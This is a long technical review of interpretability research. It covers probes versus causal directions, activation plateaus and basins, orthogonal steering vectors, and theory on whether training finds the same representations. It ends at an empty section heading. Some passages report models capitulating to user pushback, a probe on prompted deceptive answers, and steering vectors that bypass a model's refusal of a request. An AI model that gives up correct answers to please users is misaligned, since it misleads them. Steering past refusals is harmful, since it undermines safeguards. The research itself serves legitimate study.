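The first test used a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations, trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction of the next symbol depends on the probability of each hidden state, which the researchers could calculate exactly. They fitted probes for these probabilities using every possible sequence of one to eight symbols. They then changed the activations so that the probes would output chosen probabilities, and checked whether the model's predictions changed to match.

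In the other test, Llama-2-7B completed 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The probes read the person's birth year from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. To test a direction, the researchers replaced the coordinate along it in one person's activation with the coordinate from another person's. If the model used that direction for birth year, its predicted decade should have moved towards the second person's birth decade.

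| Model and method | Error in reading the target | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction or plane | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, unregularised | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, unregularised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
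| Llama, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unregularised probes read the target most accurately, but intervening along their directions had almost no effect. In Llama, the error after intervening was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The directions from the ridge probe and DAS roughly halved that error, which is still only partial control over the predicted decade.

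The ridge probe's direction was not simply the one along which the activations varied most. In Llama, the variance along it was 3.8, compared with 25,570 along the top principal direction. Increasing the penalty also improved the interventions only up to a point, after which they worked less well.

Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored their probes on the same data, and used the results of interventions on that data to choose the ridge penalty. Scoring the probes on the data they were fitted to made the unregularised probe for Llama look better at predicting birth years than it was. When they fitted it to 80 per cent of the examples and tested it on the rest, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Testing on new examples would therefore have been enough to show that the ridge probe predicts better, without interventions.

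The small transformer is better evidence that a probe can decode accurately by reading activity the model does not use. On held-out sequences, the unregularised probe's error was 0.0004, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, yet steering with the unregularised probe still had almost no effect. Chance correlations in a sample can't explain the main result for this model, because the data included every possible sequence. Emneby and colleagues do not identify the source of the small covariances, but the formula amplifies them regardless.

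The interventions along the unregularised directions were also very small. In Llama, the standard deviation along the unregularised direction was about a twentieth of that along the DAS direction, so exchanging two people's coordinates moved the activation about a twentieth as far. The experiment shows that ordinary variation along this direction has almost no effect on the output, but a larger move might still have one.

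A combination of directions might still affect the output even if each has little effect alone. To check this, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the 100 principal directions with the largest weights in the unregularised Llama probe. They found no direction that changed the output, but these 100 directions accounted for only 35 per cent of the probe's total squared weight.

### Why an angle near 90° proves little

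Random directions in a high-dimensional space are known to be nearly perpendicular, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes this precise. In 4,096 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is typically within about 1° of 90°. The angles of 84.7° and 89.8° are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the unregularised probes missed what the models used.

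By that standard, an angle of 84.7° is unusually small. Its cosine is 0.092, about six times the typical size for a random direction. The reported errors and variances imply that the unregularised probe has a weight of about 0.6 along the DAS direction, compared with about 0.3 for the ridge probe. The unregularised probe does read the direction that affects the output, but its weights in other directions are so large that the angle is still close to 90°.

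For the small transformer, the angle is between planes, because the three probabilities add up to 1 and so can vary in only two independent ways. Two planes in 64 dimensions generally form two angles, and Emneby and colleagues report the larger. For random planes, the larger angle is usually within a few degrees of 90°, so 89.8° is weak evidence. The ridge probe's 28.9° is much stronger evidence, because an angle that small would almost never occur by chance.

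Ordinary angles also treat all directions alike, even if the activations hardly vary along some of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by using the covariance matrix Σ to compare two probe directions a and b:

weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The cosine similarity weighted by Σ equals the correlation between the two probes' readings on the data used to calculate Σ. In the worked example, the probe and the direction the model uses are 87° apart by ordinary cosine similarity but only about 1° by the weighted version.

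The paper applied both measures to probes for different kinds of truthfulness. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lay in fewer than 100. The weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe for one kind worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained only 56 per cent.

The weighted measure shows whether two probes agree on ordinary activations. The m/sin θ condition depends on the unweighted angle because it allows an activation to move in any direction. Two probes can therefore agree on all ordinary data and disagree sharply after a small intervention.

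### The features behind a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompts told the model to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 98 per cent.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to describe the model's activations in terms of 16,384 learned features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the margin between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

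To test whether the overlap mattered, they removed sets of 16 features from the activations. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent of the model's answers, removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The features that ranked highly only for the probe affected the probe's reading much more than the shared features did.

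The probe was still connected with the model's behaviour, since removing its whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, which depends on how active a feature is as well as on how closely it matches the probe's direction. Removing these features changed 17.6 per cent of answers. Judging features by direction alone was misleading because it ignored how active they were, and large weights on quiet directions are misleading for much the same reason.

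The sensitivity ranking was no better. Removing its top 16 features changed only 5.4 per cent of answers, so the two lists, which overlap little, are both poor guides to the effect of removing features.

The sparse autoencoder also reconstructed the activations with an error of about a fifth of their squared size. If the probe reads something in the part the autoencoder missed, neither ranking can include it. The removals left that part in place, so the reconstruction error did not directly cause the changes in the answers. The main results come from one layer of one model, and another autoencoder might divide the same activations into different features.

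Tiwari and colleagues also considered a logistic regression probe, but left it out of their main analysis because its most important features depended too much on the amount of regularisation. As the regularisation varied, accuracy on the fitting data stayed between 98 and 100 per cent, but the most strongly regularised probe shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unregularised one. One could therefore infer almost nothing from a probe's accuracy about which features it relied on.

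### Can removing a direction show that a property is unused?

A model may still use the property a probe reads even if removing the probe's direction has no effect on the model's behaviour. Jiang gives an example in which an activation (y, y) stores the same value in both coordinates. Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate and the model reads the second. Setting the first coordinate to zero disables the probe but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, although the model depends entirely on y.

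Jiang tested for such copies in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing a probe's direction, he fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's, so the activations still contained almost all the information.

Jiang then used the repeated removal method from *Amnesic Probing*. In two larger, pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. In one of these models, removing only the probe's direction had reduced accuracy by 0.02 per cent. Even repeated removal may leave information that a linear probe can't detect, and he does not solve this problem.

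Whether a model uses a direction can also depend on the test. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models questions whose evidence contradicted common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence with about 97 per cent accuracy, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time.

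In Qwen2.5-7B, the main direction linked to the answer affected the output but did not control the answer by itself. Removing this direction almost eliminated the difference between the model's next-token probabilities for paired questions with opposite answers, but changing the activation's coordinate along it did not reliably change the model's answer. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matched question corrected 57 per cent of the answers the model had got wrong.

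### Evidence that better probes find directions the model uses

A probe's accuracy may still help predict whether its direction affects the model's behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction linked to capitulation, which is when a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. They studied eight models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

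For each question that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation when the model kept its answer from the average when it gave in, then averaged these differences across questions. They measured how well the resulting direction separated the two outcomes by its AUROC on held-out questions. Before collecting any data, they had decided to treat a direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 70 per cent and clearly above what shuffled labels would give. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters met this standard.

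They removed the direction at every layer in three models and measured how often each model still abandoned a correct answer:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in capitulation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the direction with the highest AUROC reduced capitulation in Qwen2.5-7B from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, but removing the others had no clear effect. In the smallest of the three models, the direction separated the outcomes better than chance, yet removing it had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects behaviour, while statistical significance does not.

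Three models are too few to establish this pattern. The confidence intervals for the two Qwen models overlap considerably, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that removal affected one more than the other. The Llama model belongs to a different family, and the intervention software made it repeat itself in 13 per cent of its responses, with or without the direction. Aamir and Bin Adil postponed the same test on Qwen2.5-14B, whose direction had an AUROC of 72.0 per cent. Jiang's objection also applies, because the models in which removal had no clear effect may have stored the same information along other directions.

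The findings are compatible with those of Emneby and colleagues. Aamir and Bin Adil calculated differences between averages, which doesn't involve dividing by the variance and so doesn't inflate the weights on low-variance directions. They also tested each direction on new questions. That test would have revealed the unregularised probe's poor predictions in Llama-2-7B, but not the problem in the small transformer, where the unregularised probe still made the better predictions on new sequences.

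## The opposing case: trained networks allow less freedom than geometry suggests

Counting the dimensions of a level set treats all of activation space as available, whether or not any text produces those activations. The opposing view is that text produces only a small part of the possible activations, and that the later layers of a trained network respond differently to these than to the rest.

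### Most of the space is never visited

Under superposition, an activation is the sum of a few features from a very large set. Suppose a three-dimensional space holds eight features and exactly two are active at a time. There are 28 possible pairs, so every activation lies on one of 28 planes through the origin. A randomly chosen point almost certainly lies on none of them.

The same reasoning applies to a model with 4,096-dimensional activations and 100 active features. Each activation lies in the subspace spanned by its active features, which has at most 100 dimensions, so a random change to the activation lies mostly outside that subspace. Fixing the margin between "yes" and "no" leaves 4,095 dimensions free in the whole space, but only 99 within the subspace.

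This argument rules out most of the volume of the space but leaves most of the variety. If the model has 100,000 features, there are about 10³⁴² ways to choose 100 of them, and activations with the same margin can still contain quite different features. Each subspace also probably has some thickness, because the limit on the number of active features is unlikely to be exact.

A line between two natural activations (those that real text produces) may also leave the usual region. If each has the normal 100 features and they share none, the point halfway between them has 200 features at half strength. Experiments have found that models respond to such points in a more orderly way than we would expect.

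### Plateaus and stable regions

The experiments began with GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. In *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated an activation near the start of the network towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. When they started from a natural activation, the probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. This flat region is called an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from a vector drawn from a normal distribution.

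A rotation of 40° moves an activation by about 68 per cent of its length, which is too large a change for the plateau to be explained only by the fact that smooth functions barely respond to tiny changes. Heimersheim and Mendel suggested that the network corrects errors caused by interference between features, but warned that the plateaus might have a trivial explanation. For example, a model that handles ordinary text well must give similar outputs for many slightly different inputs, which could produce plateaus without superposition.

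Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between the activations of two prompts instead. If A and B are the activations after the first layer at the last token, they replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final-layer activation had moved from its value at α = 0. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The output stayed almost the same at first, changed sharply partway along and then stayed almost the same again. Janiak and colleagues call the two flat parts stable regions.

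They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In networks with random weights, the output changed almost steadily along the line. Training therefore produces the stable regions, which are not a general property of high-dimensional space or of the transformer design.

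The output also changed steadily for prompts with similar meanings, such as two that were identical except that one ended with "breathtaking" and the other with "spectacular". Janiak and colleagues concluded that similar prompts probably share a region. The curve's shape is weak evidence for this, because untrained networks produce the same shape and have no stable regions. The curves also show change relative to the total, so they don't show whether the total was small. In the larger Qwen2 models, the results for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less.

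Stable regions appear to be much larger than the regions in which a network is exactly linear. Along a typical path between dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the units that gate the last layer changed sign, but the output jumped sharply only once. Janiak and colleagues describe this evidence as indirect because they did not measure the size or number of the regions.

### How the layers produce plateaus

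Shinkle and Heimersheim found in *Activation plateaus* (2025) that plateaus form gradually in GPT-2 Large, with each successive layer making the flat parts flatter and the jump sharper. The number of layers between the changed activation and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

To find which component caused the plateaus, they held the output of either the attention modules or the multilayer perceptrons at its average over the whole path. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the perceptron outputs removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also survived in a version of the model without layer normalisation, though that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 and was only later trained to work without it.

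The Jacobians of the perceptrons were small along the flat parts of the path and large at the jump. This extends the null-space argument, which concerns directions that have no effect at one point. On a plateau, a change has little effect over a long distance, and successive layers can compound the reduction. If each of 30 layers shrank a difference by 10 per cent, only about 4 per cent would remain.

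### Natural and artificial activations

If natural activations were simply sums of a few features, adding features together should produce realistic ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this with directions from a sparse autoencoder in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. In the simpler of their two main methods, they replaced each active direction in a natural activation with another that was active about equally often. In the other, they also preserved how strongly the directions overlapped with the most active one.

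They first moved natural activations towards each kind of target and recorded where the output changed fastest. A typical activation had a length of about 56:

| Target of the move | Average distance at which the output changed fastest |
|---|---|
| Another natural activation | 20.6 |
| Artificial, with overlaps preserved | 21.7 |
| Artificial, without overlaps preserved | 24.8 |
| Random vector with matching mean and covariance | 26.2 |

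By this test, the artificial activations with realistic overlaps were close to natural ones. But when Giglemiani and colleagues used each kind of activation as a starting point, the natural ones had flatter plateaus than every artificial kind. Reconstruction error in the autoencoder explained little of the gap. If the autoencoder's directions are close to the model's features, natural activations are a smaller set than the sums of a few features, because it matters which features are combined as well as how many.

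The targets made without preserving overlaps were further away, which explains part of the difference in the first test. The plateaus are therefore better evidence that the model responds differently to natural activations.

### Circular paths and basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied the space around natural activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They passed whole circles of activations through one or more layers. For an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length 1, the circle is

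γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and x̂ is x scaled to length 1. At θ = 0 the path is at x, at 90° it points along u, and at 180° it reaches −x. Every point has the same length, so differences in the output come only from direction.

Finlayson and colleagues took two measurements along each circle. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Speed is how fast the output moves as θ increases. They call a region a basin if speed there is low compared with the rest of the circle. The layers bring neighbouring activations closer together in a basin than elsewhere on the circle.

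For comparison, they made three kinds of artificial activation. The first had random directions but realistic lengths. They made the second by shuffling each coordinate separately across natural activations, which keeps each coordinate's average and variance. They drew the third from a Gaussian with the same averages and covariances as the natural activations.

The random directions lay outside the norm-growth basin, and the shuffled and Gaussian activations lay inside it but in a different position from the natural ones. Natural activations tended to sit on a small peak within the basin and grew moderately in length, while the artificial ones often became shorter.

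Shrinkage is surprising because a layer adds an update to the activation. If the update is v, the squared length of the result is

‖x + v‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·v + ‖v‖²

Adding an update v perpendicular to an activation x always makes the activation longer. If v is half as long as x, the result is shorter than x only when the cosine between them is below −0.25. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are so nearly perpendicular that a cosine this low would almost never occur by chance. The layers must be adding something that partly cancels the artificial activation.

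A simple threshold on norm growth separated natural from Gaussian activations well in the middle layers but poorly at some early or late ones. A second test measured the barrier of high speed between two activations on the same circle, after several layers. Pairs of natural activations usually lay in separate basins with a barrier between them, while artificial pairs tended to share one basin. The table gives the AUROC for each test:

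| Model | Norm growth, best layer (natural or Gaussian) | Norm growth, worst layer listed (natural or Gaussian) | Barrier (natural or Gaussian pairs) | Barrier (natural or shuffled pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.3% | 55.5% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 99.7% | 61.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.5% | 47.8% | 93.8% | 98.6% |

The test sets were small, with 128 natural activations for norm growth and 128 natural pairs for the barriers, and the results in the first column are somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer. Still, the barriers separated the classes well in all three models. Matching the averages and covariances of natural activations is not enough to make an activation that the layers process like a natural one. Speed after a single layer did not distinguish the two kinds, and the effect on speed appeared only over several layers.

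As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their norms grew at closer to the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves the activations into more natural regions. That is plausible, but an activation whose norm grows at a similar rate to natural ones may still be one that no prompt could produce.

### Steering from one basin to another

Basins can also correspond to kinds of behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues built steering vectors from Llama's average activations on English, Chinese and Greek encyclopaedia articles. Along these directions, each language's activations fell into a separate low-speed basin. On a path from English towards Chinese, the model's most likely token was typically English throughout the first basin and Chinese throughout the second.

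If the model's language depends on the basin, a steering vector should work best when it is just long enough to reach the middle of the target basin. The researchers tested this by comparing strengths set separately for each activation with a single strength tuned on other examples. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the separate strengths raised the share of Chinese predictions from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent and lowered the share in other scripts from 8.2 to 6.6 per cent. The ideal strength for each activation would have given 82.4 and 3.9 per cent. On encyclopaedia text, the separate strengths improved results by about one percentage point or less.

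The gains are modest, but because they come from an intervention, they are better evidence than the maps alone that the basins affect behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues also found a refusal basin in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving only the activation at the first response token into this basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and the activations at later tokens tended to stay there. They present this as an illustration and do not report how often it works.

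### Error correction that favours features

A network that computes with overlapping features has to suppress interference without suppressing the features. It should therefore respond more to a change along one feature than to an equally large change spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction, which they call feature-specific error correction, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

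They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that takes the effect past a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest effect reached along the less responsive one. They then measured the plateau-breaking angle along each direction alone and along mixtures of the two.

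Suppose we scale each direction so that a move of length 1 along it alone just reaches the threshold. If a mixed move has components a and b, their model predicts that it reaches the threshold when

|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, this is a circle, so a mixture has to go exactly as far as a pure direction. With a larger p, the curve bulges outwards and the mixture has to go further. For an equal mixture, a and b are both 2^(−1/p), so the length of the move is √2 · 2^(−1/p):

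| p | Length of an equal mixture at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.19 |
| No upper limit | 1.41 |

In the experiment, these lengths correspond to the sines of the rotation angles.

An exponent of 2 could not favour every feature under superposition, because the response would be a quadratic function with at most 4,096 independent sensitivities in a 4,096-dimensional space, and there may be many more features than that. Unequal sensitivities do not help, since if two perpendicular features have weights of 9 and 1, an equal mixture gives a response of 5, which is more than the second feature gives alone. An exponent above 2 removes this general limit but does not guarantee that every feature stands out.

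Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made 33 contrastive directions by subtracting average activations for matched prompts. They covered concepts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They compared 318 pairs of these in Gemma-2-9B with pairs of other directions:

| Kind of direction | Median p | Mean p | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
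| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Found by searching for large effects (MELBO) | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Principal directions | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. As the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

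Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards another natural activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction, which they took as a sign of sensitive feature directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim then added a note saying that baseline effects might explain much of the difference. Differences between random texts are an especially useful newer control because they have the same statistical structure as the contrastive directions but lack a shared concept, and their exponent is close to 2.

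The result for contrastive directions is therefore well supported, but the effect is small. At an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture can go only about 5 per cent further than a pure direction before it breaks the plateau. The effect might be larger for the model's true features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for test directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. The toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so these values may not carry over to language models.

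A direction with a high exponent is also not necessarily a feature. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They add that plateaus might instead arise because the layers return activations to a curved, lower-dimensional surface, without treating fixed feature directions specially.

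### More freedom nearby, less far away

The plateau experiments partly support the claim that many activations produce the same behaviour. Every activation on a plateau leads to nearly the same output, and the plateau extends in thousands of directions. The layers create this freedom by shrinking differences between activations, so it includes changes along directions that are not in any null space.

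Because of contraction, a probe can also detect a large change in an activation that has little effect on the model's behaviour. Rotating an activation by 30° towards a perpendicular direction adds a component along that direction equal to half the activation's length. A probe that reads this direction at the same layer will register the whole change, but later layers may remove most of its effect. The difference between the two activations would then be smaller at a later layer, so the amount of freedom depends on where in the network we measure it.

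Contraction makes activations near a natural one interchangeable, but the plateau they share can be wide and still occupy almost none of the space. In 768 dimensions, the directions within 40° of a given activation make up less than one part in 10¹⁴⁸ of all directions. Most distant activations therefore lie outside that plateau, and a steering vector that moves an activation far away produces the intended behaviour only if the activation lands in a suitable basin.

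These limits apply to what works, and more may be possible. Many separate plateaus may lead to the answer "Paris", since many unrelated prompts do. The experiments mostly used random pairs of texts, which usually have different continuations, so they do not show how distant activations with the same behaviour are connected. If the layers carry artificial activations into natural basins, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, the complete level set could be larger than the natural activations alone indicate.

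Rotating activations or moving them along straight lines creates activations that text may never produce, so these methods cannot measure how much natural activations vary while the behaviour stays the same. Many of the measurements also use the distance between activations in a late layer. A small distance suggests similar behaviour, but a large one could come from changes that don't affect the behaviour of interest.

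### Would training find the same representation again?

All these experiments kept the network's weights fixed. Training could change where the basins lie or which directions represent a feature, and perturbing a finished model doesn't measure these changes. Contravariance theory addresses part of the question, namely how much two networks that solve the same task can differ. According to the theory, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should have more similar representations.

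Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical version of this argument that uses two degrees of similarity between layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) turns the activations of one into those of the other. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match except in order and scale.

Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units the task uses in the earlier layer must match individually. For ReLU units, this is because each unit's output bends where its input crosses zero. If a unit in one network bends at h1 = 0 and the corresponding unit in the other bends at h1 + h2 = 0, no affine map can remove either bend or move it to match the other, so the networks would not be weakly aligned at the next layer.

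This works only for units that have some inputs on each side of the bend and whose output the next layer uses. If solving the task requires at least m such units in a layer of d units, the theorem guarantees that at least m/d of the layer's units will match. In a layer of 1,000 units, the guaranteed match is at least 80 per cent if the task requires 800 such units, but only 5 per cent if it requires 50.

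A second set of theorems shows that weak alignment in the last layers extends backwards one layer at a time if every earlier layer is minimal, which roughly means that it has no redundant units. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

When the match at the end is only approximate, the error can grow at each step back. Suppose the error starts at 0.01 and can double at every layer, each layer has 4,096 units, and a unit counts as matching at 90 per cent accuracy. The bound then guarantees that more than 99 per cent of units match after five steps, but it guarantees nothing after ten. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated how much the error actually grows in standard networks.

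It is also unclear whether real networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that real networks may use a moderate or high proportion of their units, because larger language models keep performing better. But this shows only that some of the added units are useful, and many could still be redundant. The networks with spare units that Theiss and colleagues studied show how much redundancy can matter. Yamins and Nayebi account for redundancy by separating a shared core from a part that the task leaves free, and they accept that the free part can dominate a direct comparison.

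Training does not choose weights evenly from the whole space, so a set of exceptions could matter even if it has zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

The theory predicts that transformers will show strong alignment inside the attention modules and multilayer perceptrons but only weak alignment in the residual stream, where researchers often place probes. Two minimal models could therefore hold the same information in the residual stream along different directions. A probe trained on one could then work on the other only after a suitable affine map was applied to the activations.

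The theory also applies to the whole task rather than to a single behaviour. Two networks may have to represent language similarly to predict it well, but they could still differ in how they represent a property that has little effect on prediction. Further training with a new objective changes the task, so the theorems do not imply that the original representation will remain.

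## Different mechanisms, or different routes into one?

The plateau and basin experiments suggest that later layers can make different activations more similar. Two different activations that produce the same behaviour may therefore become alike within a few layers and share the rest of the computation. Alternatively, the model may have separate mechanisms that each produce the behaviour.

Suppose the output is again h1 + h2. One network might add h1 and h2 in the next layer and pass on only the sum. Another might process them in separate components for ten layers and add the results at the end. Both networks output 2 for (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), but the first has one mechanism with two routes into it, while the second has two mechanisms. All routes must meet eventually because they lead to the same set of next-token scores, so the dispute is about how early they meet.

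### Copies and unlike parts

Biologists draw a similar distinction between redundancy and degeneracy. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, recall an old observation that skilled blacksmiths hit the same point every time with a different arm movement. They explain such cases using concepts from Edelman and Tononi. Redundant parts are interchangeable copies that do the same thing in every situation. Degenerate parts are different from each other but have the same effect on a particular output, so their effects must differ in some situations.

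Observing the parts in a single situation can't show whether they are copies of each other. Paclet and Duprat cite a 2021 experiment on two nerve circuits that control a crab's stomach. The circuits worked equally well under normal conditions and behaved alike under one disturbance, but they behaved differently under another, which copies would not have done.

The answer also depends on which output we choose, much as it does with the three grades of sameness. Two patterns of nerve signals may bend an elbow by about the same amount but differ in their timing.

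Equal scores on a set of prompts, such as those in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, could therefore come from copies of one mechanism, from different mechanisms, or from different routes that lead almost immediately into the same mechanism.

### Eight hundred vectors that write code

In 2024, a researcher found more than 800 mutually perpendicular steering vectors that each led Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat to write code. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually perpendicular.

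The search started from a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. The researcher had found it with MELBO, which looks for vectors with large effects on a later layer. Gradient descent then produced a new vector that gave nearly the same average activation at layer 16 as the original on one prompt. After each step, the program removed any component along the vectors already found. Repeating this gave 1,558 vectors before their lengths fell towards zero.

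The researcher judged the vectors mainly by reading the model's answers to one request it would normally refuse. Most of the first 800 or so produced Python, and some produced other languages such as JavaScript. The vectors became less reliable as the count neared 900, and after about the 1,030th, most no longer produced code. The researcher also compared the vectors' next-token probabilities with the original vector's, and they stayed close until about the 700th. The behaviour carried over to other kinds of prompt, but the evidence is mostly individual answers, not success rates.

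The new vectors had lengths of about 20, nearly three times that of the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, they stopped producing code.

One proposed explanation was that a model stores a common concept such as code many times so that it can combine the concept with others without much interference. If so, rarer concepts should have fewer vectors. But about 800 vectors also seemed to work for two less common behaviours, answering like an alien species and setting science problems. The similar counts suggest that the number of vectors depends more on the search or the size of the space than on the concept.

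### One direction shared by all?

A simpler explanation is that the model has one true direction for writing code and each of the 800 vectors has a small component along it. Similarly, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have a component along (1, 1, 0).

Bessel's inequality limits how large these components can be. If u1, u2 and so on are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and d is the true direction, also of length 1, then

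(u1 · d)² + (u2 · d)² + … ≤ 1

If 800 mutually orthogonal vectors all have a cosine of at least c with a direction d, then 800c² can't exceed 1, so c is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. At most 11 such vectors could each have a cosine of 0.3 with d.

A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation about 0.71 along d. The original vector, of length 7, would move it equally far with a cosine of 0.10. The lengths are therefore compatible with the explanation. If the longer vector were shortened to 7, it would move the activation only 0.25 along d, which may be too little to produce code.

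Researchers could test this explanation in two ways. If the original vector has a cosine of 0.6 with d, it moves the activation 4.2 along d, so it should still produce code when its length is cut from 7 to about 1. A few dozen random vectors of length 20 should also include some that produce code, because about 1 in 18 random directions in 2,048 dimensions has a cosine of at least 0.035 with d.

In the averaging test, the average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal and no code. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, under which the average should work at least as well as any one of the vectors. If each vector moves the activation 0.71 along d, so does their average, and their perpendicular components partly cancel.

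The weakness of this test is that averaging also shortens the vector. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is about 4.5 for n = 20. When the researcher restored averages to their original length, they did produce code. The table compares the results with the predictions of two rules, one based on movement along d and the other on squared length:

| Vector added | Length | Movement along d | Squared length | Produced code? |
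|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new vector | 20 | 0.71 | 400 | Yes |
| The same vector, shortened | 7 | 0.25 | 49 | No |
| Average of 20 vectors | 4.5 | 0.71 | 20 | No |
| Average of 20, restored to length 20 | 20 | 3.2 | 400 | Yes |

Movement along d alone can't explain why a single vector worked and the average didn't, because both move the activation 0.71 along d. A threshold on squared length fits all four results. It ignores direction, so it can't be the whole explanation, but the comparison suggests that the response is nonlinear. For example, a vector may need to be long enough to move the activation off a plateau. The average of two vectors, with a length of about 14, produced code only some of the time, which fits this idea.

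Even if the one-direction explanation were right, the model could still have more than one mechanism. Any smooth numerical measure of code-writing has a gradient, and every small change that raises the measure to first order has a positive component along that gradient. In the example with output h1 + h2, the gradient points along (1, 1, 0) whether the network adds the two coordinates immediately or processes them separately for ten layers first.

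### Meeting by layer 16

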